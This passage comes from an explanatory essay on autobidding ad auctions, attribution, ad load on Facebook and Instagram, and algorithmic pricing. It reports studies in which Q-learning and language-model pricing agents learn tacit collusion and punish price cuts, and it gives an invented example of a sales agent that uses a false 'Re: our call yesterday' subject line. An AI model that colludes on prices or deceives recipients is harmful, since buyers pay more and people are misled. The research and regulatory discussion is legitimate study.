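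It is also unclear whether the platforms overuse users' attention. In both simulations, ad load rises under separate owners mainly because each platform ignores how its extra ad space lowers the price on the other. Two rival owners of billboards in the same town would do the same, even if passers-by could take in any number of posters. Katz and Allcott find that Meta shows slightly fewer ads than would be best for everybody together, 53.3 per user per day compared with 54.3 in their model, because it holds back ads to keep prices high. Part of a single owner's restraint is therefore ordinary monopoly pricing.

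Both teams also assumed that Meta already sets the ad load that earns it the most, and inferred advertisers' demand from that assumption rather than measuring how advertisers respond to prices. If Meta holds back ads for some other reason, such as fear of regulators or a wish to keep growing, the estimates are wrong. Katz and Allcott had to add an unexplained cost to Instagram's ads to make the numbers fit. When they assumed instead that Instagram's users are much more sensitive to ads than Facebook's, a split lowered Instagram's ad load. They prefer their main version because the alternative requires a sensitivity that seems too high. The experiments support that judgement, but even the direction of the effect depends on it.

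Both models omit some possible effects of a split. Separate companies might compete on privacy or feed quality, as the FTC hoped, or might target ads less well without Meta's shared systems.

### Whether more time means people are better off

In Anderson and Peitz's model, people are better off exactly when they spend more total time on the platforms, so time spent online is "a simple observable measure" of whether a change has helped them. The reasoning is that people divide their time in their own best interest, so if the other uses of an evening are as good as before and people spend more of it online, the platforms must have improved.

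Both conditions are doubtful for social media. As the experiment on phone limits showed, people often lack self-control here, so some of the extra time is time they would rather not spend. The other uses of an evening may also get worse. If the office manager's friends all move their plans to a group on Instagram, she will spend more time there, but partly because she would now miss more by staying away. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were in a similar position.

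Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues provide a more direct reason for doubt. They asked participants how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, before the experiment and again six weeks into it. Hiding the ads raised time on Facebook but did not detectably change this amount. Replacing people's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else did not detectably change it either, though this treatment eventually cut active time by 13%. The researchers asked their question before the full drop, and because answers to such questions vary widely, they could have missed a small change in value.

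The estimates of users' gains and losses in both simulations need the same caution, because they are based on what people chose to do when researchers paid them to use the apps less. Katz and Allcott acknowledge that their model leaves out addiction. If a split led to more ads and the ads drove some people off their phones, those who wanted to cut down would benefit, and the $10 loss would be an overestimate. The correction is probably small, because few people leave when ads increase.

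## Automated bidding for the same moment of attention

Once a platform has decided how many ads to show, it has to decide whose ads to show. As the office manager reads a news article on her train home, several companies want the space between two of its paragraphs. An auction picks which one gets it in a fraction of a second.

### From a tap to an ad

When she taps the link, the news site sends an ad exchange a description of the space and whatever it knows about her. The exchange invites bids from advertisers' software. Each program predicts how likely she is to click on its ad or buy something, and bases its bid on that prediction. The exchange gives the space to the highest bidder, and the ad loads with the article.

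In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a company seeking profit can bid what the ad space is worth to it. Bidding less would sometimes lose a space it could have bought at a profit, and bidding more would sometimes win one at a loss. Google moved its ad exchange from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019.

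Many advertisers now use an autobidder, software that bids for them given a goal and a limit. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), describes the two most common limits, a budget and a return target. An advertiser might ask for as many clicks as possible on a budget of $500 a day, or as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 each, without mentioning profit in either case.

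Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, worked out the best bid under such limits. For a return target of T dollars per sale in a second-price auction, it is

bid = (T + 1/α) × v,

where v is the chance that the ad leads to a sale and α is the number of extra sales the software could get if the advertiser let it overspend the target by one dollar. Suppose the target is $20, the chance of a sale is 1%, and an extra dollar would bring in a tenth of a sale. The software then bids $30 per expected sale, or 30 cents for the space, although at the target it is worth only 20 cents. The software can afford this because it has bought other sales for less than $20, which keeps the average within the limit.

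Like the boats in Gordon's fishery, an autobidder acts on an average. It keeps buying until the average sale only just meets the target, so the last sale costs more than it brings in. The fishermen's surplus was lost to extra effort, while the advertiser's goes to whoever sells the ad space.

### Half the value at worst

An autobidder can also take a slot from an advertiser who values it far more. Suppose a shoe shop and a bookshop bid for two slots in second-price auctions. The first slot is worth $10 to the shoe shop and nothing to the bookshop. The second is worth $1 to the shoe shop and $10 to the bookshop. Each shop has told its software to win as much value as possible without spending more in total than the slots it wins are worth to the shop.

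The shoe shop's software bids eleven times what each slot is worth to the shop. It gets the first slot for nothing, since nobody else wants it, and the second for the bookshop's bid of $10. It has won $11 of value for $10, which satisfies its instructions. The bookshop's software can't outbid it, because it would have to pay $11 for a slot worth $10 to the bookshop. The two slots produce $11 of value when they could have produced $20.

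If both shops had bid for profit, the bookshop would have won the second slot for $1. The shoe shop's profit would have been $10 instead of $1. Only the platform gains, because it collects $10 instead of $1.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that when every advertiser uses an optimal autobidder, total value in equilibrium is at least half of what a central planner could achieve, so the loss can't get much worse than this. They count value only up to what each advertiser's limits allow it to pay.

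The proof is short when each advertiser has only a return target. For each slot, either the advertiser who values it most wins and collects the full value, or someone else wins and pays at least that much, since nobody in these auctions gains by bidding below their own value. Across all slots, the value collected in the first case plus the payments made in the second is therefore at least the best possible total. Neither part can exceed the value that all advertisers receive, because nobody pays more in total than they get, so that value is at least half of the best total. In the example, the first slot contributes $10 of value and the second $10 of payments, and the shops' $11 is just over half of $20.

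Later work extends the guarantee to other auctions and bidders:

| Auction | What bidders maximize | Guaranteed share of the best total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price | Value, with a return target | 50% |
| First-price | Value, with a return target | 50% |
| First-price | Value for some, profit for others | 46% |
| First-price | Profit, with a budget | 46% |
| Second-price | Profit, with a budget | 50% |
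| Generalized second-price | Profit, with a budget | 39% |

The last three rows come from *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026). The generalized second-price auction sells several positions on a page at once, and each winner pays a price based on the next-highest bid. The guarantee for both second-price formats in these rows requires that nobody bids above their value. The guarantee also covers some software that keeps learning and never settles on fixed bids.

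For generalized second-price auctions with return targets, the floor depends on how bidders behave. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves a floor of one half in equilibrium for shopping ads. But the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues reports that there is no floor if we assume only that no bidder would do better by bidding its plain values.

Platforms can sometimes guarantee more than one half. With only two bidders, an auction that sometimes gives the slot to the runner-up raises the guarantee to about 53%, or 56% if winners also pay their own bids. Nobody has found a random rule that keeps the guarantee above one half by a fixed margin regardless of how many bidders take part. If the platform can estimate each advertiser's value as at least half the true value and never more than it, it can guarantee 75% by setting minimum prices and adjusting bids.

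Steering bidders towards a better equilibrium is harder. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that even deciding whether a second-price market has an equilibrium with welfare noticeably above half the optimum is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. The proof embeds many copies of a misallocation like the shoe shop's.

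All of these figures are worst-case bounds, and real auctions may lose much less. The waste also differs from overuse of attention, because the reader sees two ads whichever shop wins the second slot.

### When bidding programs learn from each other

Autobidders have to learn what to bid while their rivals are learning too. The survey describes one case in which two bidders can settle into either of two stable patterns, depending on where they start, and another in which three bidders' bids may cycle forever. For some common learning methods, researchers have proved that the market is still, on average, at least half as efficient as the best possible outcome, even if bids never settle.

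Learning can also lower the price of a slot. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders who each valued every slot at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each bidder used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each bid's long-run payoff, usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In second-price auctions, competition raised the seller's revenue to 0.95 per slot, the highest bid allowed. In first-price auctions, the seller earned an average of 0.24.

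Nobody had programmed the bidders to cooperate, and they kept no record of past auctions beyond their estimates. To find the cause, Banchio and Skrzypacz changed one feature at a time. Allowing only small changes in bids made little difference. Bidders in second-price auctions still rose to high bids when they started with low ones. But when the researchers added an artificial pull towards lower bids, second-price bidding fell as well.

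A first-price auction gives the winner a reason to lower its bid. A bidder who wins with 0.60 against a rival's 0.20 gradually learns that 0.25 would have won at a lower price, so it bids less, and the two bids tend to meet again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner has no such reason because its payment doesn't depend on its own bid.

Telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won removed most of the gap. The programs could then update their estimates for every bid at once, and they learned that a low bid would have lost. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched to first-price auctions.

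The result depends on how the bidders are designed. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the low bids to the settings of the Q-learners, whose high initial estimates can leave them stuck. Revenue recovers when the two bidders have different settings or more bidders take part. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the type of auction hardly mattered for basic Q-learners, and the number of bidders mattered more. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders learned from information about each auction, while first-price auctions earned more when the bidders paced their spending. Pacing is closer to what autobidders do, so the 0.24 figure is a poor guide to real ad markets.

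An advertising agency that bids for several clients wouldn't need to learn any of this. If one agency handled both shops, it could leave the second slot to the bookshop by not bidding for the shoe shop. The slots would again produce $20 of value, and the platform would collect nothing unless it had set a minimum price. Low bids help advertisers at the seller's expense. Like the misallocated slot, they leave the number of ads the same, at least until the seller adds more to make up the lost revenue. Similar learning by programs that set product prices affects the public more directly, because it can make people pay more.

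### What the price of a slot leaves out

In a second-price auction where profit-seeking advertisers bid what a slot is worth to them, the winner pays what the runner-up would have gained from it. The price therefore covers one externality, the runner-up's loss, but not the reader's irritation or the loss to an advertiser that tries to reach her ten minutes later, after she has stopped looking at ads.

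The economists Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed charging advertisers for the cost their ads impose on users. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The platform estimates each ad's cost to the user and subtracts it from the bid before ranking the bidders. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

Suppose one advertiser bids 5 cents for a flashing ad that causes the reader 3 cents' worth of annoyance, and another bids 4 cents for a quiet ad that causes 1 cent's worth. An ordinary second-price auction picks the flashing ad. If the platform charges advertisers for the annoyance, the adjusted bids are 2 and 3 cents, so the quiet ad wins and its advertiser pays 3 cents, including the charge. If every adjusted bid were negative, the platform would leave the space empty, so the charge can also reduce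 the number of ads.

With profit-seeking bidders, the best outcome for users and advertisers together is then an equilibrium. This may not hold with autobidders. Deng and colleagues point out that an autobidder multiplies its values before bidding, while the charge stays the same size. If the multiplier is large, the charge hardly affects the ranking.

Automated bidding can leave no net benefit even when there is only one advertiser. Suppose one slot is worth $10 to the advertiser and costs users $1, while another is worth $1 and costs users $10. With no rivals, the advertiser pays only a charge equal to the cost to users. An advertiser seeking profit would buy only the first slot, for a net benefit of $9. An autobidder told only to keep total spending within total value bids ten times what each slot is worth and wins both. It pays $11 for $11 of value, while users bear $11 of costs, so the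 net benefit is zero.

Deng and colleagues prove that when autobidders and user costs are both present, the auction cannot guarantee any fraction of the best total in the worst case. This is a theoretical case of compounding. The charge handles user costs if bidders seek profit, and autobidders still achieve at least half of the best total when there are no user costs. For an advertiser that wants profit, value within a spending limit is a flawed proxy, and that flaw stops the charge from correcting for user costs.

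The researchers fix this by multiplying the charge too. In the example, charging ten times the user cost raises the price of the first slot to $10 and the second to $100. The autobidder can then afford only the first, and the net benefit returns to $9. With many bidders, using a separate multiplier for each auction guarantees half of the best total, and using one for each bidder guarantees a quarter, but a single multiplier for everybody provides no guarantee. Tests on data adapted from a large ad platform showed marked improvements, though the researchers intended their designs as demonstrations, not for practical use.

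### A charge that ends at the platform's edge

Even a well-designed charge covers only the harm that the platform setting it has reason to count, and a commercial platform would naturally measure harm as a loss in its own future revenue. Suppose a misleading supplement ad earns its seller 5 cents but makes the office manager less willing to click on later ads, which costs the news site and five other platforms 1 cent each. The news site charges 1 cent and may well accept the ad, although the total harm of 6 cents exceeds what the ad earns. A company that owned all six platforms would charge 6 cents and reject it.

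If the news site charged the full 6 cents, the seller could advertise to the same person elsewhere. The effect of a charge on one platform therefore depends on how easily advertisers can switch to another.

On 19 January 2025, the day a ban was due to take effect, TikTok was unavailable in the United States for 14 hours. In *The cost of banning TikTok*, Donati and Fong (2025) compared Facebook and Instagram advertising in the United States with that in 32 countries where TikTok stayed available. They used daily data from Meta's public ad library on nearly 30,000 advertisers that ran ads about social issues, elections or politics, the only category for which the library reports spending and views.

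On the day of the outage, these advertisers' spending on Meta rose by 22.4% relative to other countries, and by 32% among those that had used TikTok in the previous year. The price of a thousand ad views rose by 12.1%. Large advertisers increased their spending about three times as much as small ones, and spending on Meta stayed high for the following week.

Some of this might reflect the presidential inauguration the next day. To check, Donati and Fong looked at more than 90,000 advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products, and found that the number of ads they ran rose by 8.7%. They could not check prices for these advertisers. TikTok also bans political ads, and only 12% of the American advertisers in the main sample had used it in the previous year, so the price figure may not apply to retailers. Donati and Fong acknowledge that a permanent ban might cause a larger shift than a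 one-day outage during which TikTok's future was uncertain.

The simulations of a split between Facebook and Instagram lacked data on how readily advertisers switch. This outage shows that a noticeable amount of ad money can move within a day, although it involved a different pair of companies and so can't fill that gap. If only one platform charged advertisers for annoying ads, it might therefore lose those ads quickly while its users kept seeing them elsewhere.

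The extra spending did not detectably increase views. Views per active advertiser fell by an estimated 1%, though the data are consistent with anything from a 10% fall to an 8% rise. We would expect this when more advertisers compete for a limited number of slots, because the slots become more expensive while the reader sees about as many ads as before. An open inbox has no such limit, so more senders mean more messages. Over time, however, ad platforms can respond to higher prices by adding slots.

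### Several systems claim one sale

So far we have assumed that each autobidder has accurate data on what its ads achieved. In practice, a buyer often sees several ads on different platforms, and someone has to decide which of them led to the sale. Advertisers call this attribution.

Suppose the office manager sees a pair of shoes in a video ad on Monday. On Wednesday she searches for them and clicks on a search ad. On Friday, while on the train, she sees a banner ad for the same shoes and buys them. If the three ad systems keep separate records, each may record the sale as its own. With a target of $20 per sale, each autobidder can then follow its instructions, spend $20 on her and meet the target by its own records, although the shop has spent $60 on one sale.

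Last-touch attribution is a common way to count each sale only once. It gives all the credit to the last ad before the purchase, so every system has a reason to reach the buyer last. The safest way to do this is to show one more ad to people who are about to buy anyway, such as someone who has left shoes in an online basket. The video that first interested the buyer gets no credit, so software that maximizes credited sales will bid less for people who have never heard of the shop. Bidding concentrates instead on the moment just before a purchase, when an ad may make the least difference.

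Sharing the credit can itself produce overuse. In a simple example, the shop pays $20 for a sale and divides it between two ad companies in proportion to the ads each showed the buyer. Each ad costs $1 to place, and one from each company is enough to make the sale. If both stop at one, each keeps $9. But a company that shows a second ad gets two thirds of the credit and keeps $11.33. The two stop adding ads only when each has shown five. The buyer has then seen ten ads when two would have been enough, and each company keeps $5 instead of $9.

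This is Manheim's contest for shares of a fixed resource, except that each company increases its share by taking more of the buyer's attention. In his version, the higher bids wasted only money. The numbers here are invented, but the incentive exists wherever credit rises with the number of ads and extra ads are cheap.

*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) studies advertisers who use several publishers to reach the same consumers. Ads on one site often change how well ads on another work, and Berman finds that publishers can't remove the resulting inefficiency by their own actions. He also finds that attribution can help advertisers adjust their strategies by creating a kind of virtual competition among publishers, so the choice of attribution rule matters a great deal.

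The shop is in a better position than anyone in Gordon's fishery because it pays all three systems and can change how it rewards them. It could withhold one system's ads from a random group of customers and pay that system only for the extra sales among the rest, so it would no longer pay for purchases that would have happened anyway. But the shop would measure only its own sales, so it wouldn't detect that she scrolled past a theatre's ad on Friday because she had already seen too many ads for shoes.

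## Pricing algorithms and the opposite failure, collusion

In the message game, senders earn more as a group if they all hold back. Competing shops also earn more if they all avoid cutting prices, but their customers then pay more. Regulators worry that pricing software could learn this restraint by itself. Research on this possibility provides some of the best evidence on how separately run programs affect each other, though the harm in this case comes from too much restraint, the opposite of overuse.

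### The same restraint, with buyers

The message game has the same arithmetic as Cournot's model of rival sellers. Suppose two bakeries with no costs bake X loaves between them, and every loaf sells for 12 − X dollars. When they compete, each bakes four, so they sell eight loaves at $4 and earn $32 together. If they agreed to bake three each, they would sell six at $6 and earn $36.

Buyers gain the difference between what a loaf is worth to them and what they pay. This comes to X²/2 across all buyers, or $32 for eight loaves and $18 for six. The agreement would give the bakeries $4 more and cost their customers $14.

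When senders hold back, an overloaded recipient may benefit along with them, as she did in Anderson and de Palma's example. But if she would like to read more than she gets, their restraint leaves her worse off, as it does the bakeries' customers.

Programs can learn to hold back in this game. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which firms chose how much to produce using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the low bids in simulated ad auctions. The firms produced less than the competitive amount and earned more. If sales agents also learned to hold back, the office manager would get fewer emails.

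### Learning to punish price cuts

Firms can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists call this tacit collusion and measure it against the competitive price, the equilibrium price when each seller considers only its current profit.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can reach a collusive outcome. As Frick (2026) describes in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, two programs each chose among 15 prices and could base the choice on both firms' last prices. Each program therefore had 225 possible situations and 3,375 running estimates. After about a million periods, prices settled above the competitive level.

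Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether punishment kept prices up in this game. They copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared the copy with the original. When the forced cut was 10 cents, the rival cut its own price by about 13 cents, and the program that had cut first lost money overall. A rival that maximized only its current profit would have cut by 3 or 4 cents.

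If a period lasts an hour, a million periods take more than a century. Frick used a more advanced learning method, which treats prices as a continuous scale and uses each result to learn about neighbouring prices too. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or just under six years. In 36% of Frick's tests, the rival's learned response made a one-period price change unprofitable. In the other tests, such a change typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent.

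### Leaving the rival out of the data

Sellers can also reach high prices by misreading their own sales figures. Suppose two coffee shops have no costs and each sells 12 − 2p + r cups, where p is its own price and r is the other shop's price. At the competitive price of $4, each shop sells eight cups and earns $32. If both charged $6, each would sell six cups and earn $36.

If one shop raises its price from $4 to $5 and the other doesn't, its sales fall from eight cups to six. If both raise their prices at the same time, each shop's sales fall only to seven. A pricing program that has no record of the other shop's price will then underestimate how many sales a shop loses by raising its price alone. If the two shops' prices always move together, the program will estimate sales at 12 − p, where p is the shop's price in dollars, and set a price of $6, the same price a single owner of both shops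 would choose.

Prices might move together because the shops experiment at the same time. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) reviews earlier work on this. In one 2021 model, two firms running identical learning programs in a market without random noise were making the same choices by the third round. In a 2026 model, prices rose when experiments were linked but reached the competitive level when they were independent.

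Baek and colleagues find that prices can start moving together even when firms experiment independently. In their model, each firm tries random prices for a while. It then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales, and charges the price it calculates from that curve.

If both coffee shops first experiment around $3, each program calculates that $3.75 would be better. Both shops raise their prices, so each loses fewer sales than it would have if it had raised its price alone. Each program therefore underestimates how much customers mind the increase and raises the price again. Baek and colleagues prove that the prices keep moving together, so the error does not disappear as data accumulate.

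If the firms are identical, experiment little at first and run their programs long enough, prices that start below the competitive level rise to what a single owner would charge. Prices that start between those two levels stay where they are. With two firms, at least a quarter of the pairs of starting prices guarantee that prices end above the competitive level. Larger random experiments at the start weaken the effect, because they give each program more evidence about what happens when it changes its price alone.

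Baek and colleagues also simulated the Boston rental market with 801 representative homes, treating each as a separate firm. Rents ended above the competitive level for a wide range of starting rents, and most of the rise came within 50 rounds of repricing. They stayed near that level mainly when they had started there. A single owner of all the homes would have charged about 25% more than the competitive level.

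This is the closest pricing research comes to a case of separate proxies compounding. Each program maximizes the profit that its own records predict, and the other programs' behaviour makes that proxy flawed. The errors add up for buyers, but they offset the damage that sellers would otherwise do to each other by competing, much as five overcautious measures nearly corrected the overuse in the message game.

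### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017 (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024).

No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. In a summary under the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the share of such stations at about 20%. Because stations that buy the software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their profits, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

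Adopting the software raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. This suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only made stations better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too.

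In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, but only from about a year later. Each station became no more likely to follow a rival's price rise. It did become more likely to match a price cut at once, and a station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match every cut.

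Those findings fit learned punishment, but rival stations may have bought the same software, and its supplier could then have linked their prices. The researchers could not observe which software each station had bought. The timing is also hard to explain, because a program that changes its price once an hour makes fewer than 9,000 changes a year, while Frick's programs needed 50,000 periods. Part of the explanation may be that suppliers first train their software on past prices and sales, as Clark and Ershov describe.

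### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices from written instructions, without such training. Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each of two competing firms in a market like Calvano's. Every period, each model received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation.

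The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. In one, they repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, and profits with the first came close to what a single owner would earn. The general result held when they repeated the work with GPT-5.2.

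Some of the models' notes mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars, and had it set prices again. It set higher prices than in the original run.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the price a single owner would choose. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive price.

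High prices also do not prove that the models would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu ran their forced-cut test on nine language-model sellers that had instructions but no training in the game, and only one punished the cut. Some of the others appeared to set prices by habit. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which should make no difference, those sellers' prices moved relative to the competitive level.

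Tran and Yu also trained a small model against different opponents. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable when two copies of the model competed. Paired copies of the first model earned about as much as paired copies of the second, so one could not have told from profits alone which model would respond to a cut.

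### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair a program with a copy of itself. The AI systems the office manager deals with come from different companies and have different goals, so experiments in which the sellers differ from each other are more relevant.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested sellers run by versions of the model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers told to prioritize the long run raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one seller prioritized only the short run, and 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. When a DeepSeek-R1 seller competed with a Q-learning program, the increase was between 2% and 8%. But a large model and a smaller one raised prices 21% above the competitive level, with the large model setting a high price and the smaller one following.

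The number of sellers also affected prices. With three patient sellers, prices rose 36% above the competitive level, more than with two, but only 11% with four and 3% with five.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers run by the cheapest models from four providers. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner would have charged 2.05. In the last column of the table, 0% means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned as much as a single owner would.

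| The four sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that customers left, and the sellers earned less than competitive firms would. Anyone who looked only at profits could have mistaken this for fierce competition.

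Across all the combinations, mixed markets captured 31% of the possible gain and unmixed ones 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were competing mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle high, and its presence appeared to lift prices. But the evidence for any single pairing is weak, because none had a significant effect after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The only mixed market clearly less collusive than the average unmixed one was the market with one seller of each kind.

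When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini kept prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and made more profit. Gemini seldom responded to their undercutting once prices had settled, so the gap lasted.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, where sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer. In this market, most standard learning programs end up near the competitive price. The outcome for language models depended on how the researchers set them up. Two models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Two that worked from summaries and revised their pricing every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

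When the set-ups differed, one model sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge a little less and take the customers. The first then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost, although they never settled.

Differences in speed can also raise prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show in a model that when one firm adopts better pricing technology, all firms can charge higher prices without colluding. A slow seller has less reason to cut its price if a faster rival will respond before customers notice. The German stations did not fit this prediction, since margins stayed the same when only one of two stations adopted the software.

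### Two parts of one purchase

In one kind of market, separate pricing does resemble a fishery. Suppose the office manager is planning a weekend on an island with one ferry company and one hotel. If the ferry charges p₁ and the hotel charges p₂, the number of people who make the trip is 12 − p₁ − p₂. Neither company has any costs.

This example uses the numbers from the message game, with dollars of price in place of messages. When the ferry company raises its fare, some travellers stay at home, and the hotel bears part of the loss. The ferry company likewise loses money when the hotel raises its price. Each ends up charging $4, so the trip costs $8, four people travel, and each company earns $16.

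A single owner would charge $6 for the whole trip and earn $36. The two companies together earn $4 less than that, and the travellers' total gain falls from $18 to $8. The bakeries' customers benefited from having two sellers, but here the travellers and the companies would both do better with one.

If five companies each sold an essential part of the trip, the total price would be $10 and only two people would go. Each company sets its price without counting the sales the others lose as a result, so together they overuse the traveller's willingness to pay.

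Attention can work the same way when a person must deal with several systems to get one thing. Before the office manager can read a news article, she may have to close a newsletter box, answer a request to send notifications and wait for an advert. If a different company runs each of these and counts only its own responses, each has a reason to ask for a little more of her attention, and she may give up on the article. A publisher that controls all three could take the loss of a reader into account and ask for less.

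### Instructions, penalties and the law

Telling language models not to collude has had limited success. In Garra's experiment, a written warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Under the first set of instructions, deducting expected damages from the models' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new seller that priced at random lowered them further.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in markets where language models chose how much of two products to make. Firms in such markets can collude by each leaving one product to the other. Without any rules, half of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban did not reliably help, but the share fell to 5.6% when an outside system looked for signs of collusion and applied published penalties.

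Competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms, so, as Clark and Ershov point out, a firm usually breaks no law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise. Authorities have a stronger case when rivals share data. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in a case that Keppo and colleagues describe as aimed at information-sharing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old.

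California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's law forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or from pressuring others to follow the algorithm's prices. New York's law forbids landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates among them. Neither law seems to cover two coffee shops whose separate programs each fail to record the other's price.

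### From prices to attention

Pricing programs can learn to hold back from cutting prices, but the evidence makes it seem unlikely that senders would learn to hold back from sending to an ordinary inbox. Two petrol stations can see each other's prices within minutes and punish a cut. A sales agent can't see how many other emails the office manager received that day. It could punish a rival only by sending more, which would also hurt every other sender and annoy her. The price rises in Keppo and colleagues' experiment nearly disappeared with five sellers, and she hears from dozens of senders. Tacit restraint is more plausible between two large platforms that can each see how many ads the other shows.

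Leaving rivals out of the data is a more likely problem, since few senders could include them if they tried. In the message game, the effect of this error depends on how the senders' volumes move. Suppose two senders always increase their messages together. Each extra message then seems to lower the worth of a message by 2, because the sender attributes the whole drop to its own message when the rival's extra message causes half of it. Each sender therefore sends only three messages, for a total of six, which is the joint optimum, so the same error that raises the price of coffee would reduce the number of messages in the inbox.

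If one sender tends to cut back when the other sends more, the error is reversed, and each sender detects little harm from its extra messages and sends more than four. Senders that avoid each other's busy days might make this error, while senders that follow the same weekly calendar might make the first one. Baek and colleagues' proof covers only prices, which tend to rise and fall together, so it doesn't show which error is more common among senders.

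The simulated buyers are also simpler than people. They are demand formulas that respond to today's prices, so they do not tire, hold grudges or stop opening messages. The experiments show that separate programs can end up far from the equilibrium simple theory predicts, in either direction, but they do not measure how much human attention those programs use. To measure that, researchers would need records of what many senders sent to the same people and how those people responded.

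## Trust and reviewing time worn down by automated messages

Few records are that detailed. But automated messages have already flooded email, the telephone and the security inboxes of software projects, and in each case someone measured part of the damage. These cases are also relevant to trust, which the main congestion models leave out.

### One sender's gain and everyone's reputation

Suppose a hundred operators run sales agents that email the office manager, and she can't tell the senders apart. One agent uses the subject line "Re: our call yesterday", although there was no call. This earns the agent's operator an extra $20, but it also makes her quicker to delete later emails from strangers. That costs the hundred operators $100 in later sales, or $1 each, so the operator whose agent used the trick is still $19 ahead. If all hundred use it once, each gains $20 but loses $100.

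The operators have used up their collective reputation with her, even though each sent only one email. In *Collective Reputation and Quality*, Winfree and McCluskey (2005) treat this kind of reputation as a common resource. They were writing about food, since a shopper often knows that an apple comes from Washington State but not who grew it.

In their model, N firms each sell a fixed amount, and the price depends on the group's reputation R. Reputation drifts towards the average quality of what the group sells:

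dR/dt = s(average quality − R),

where s is the speed at which buyers learn. A firm that sells poor apples at the price that earlier, better apples earned is drawing down the stock. In the long run, each firm chooses its quality q so that

p′(R) = (1 + rN/s) c′(q).

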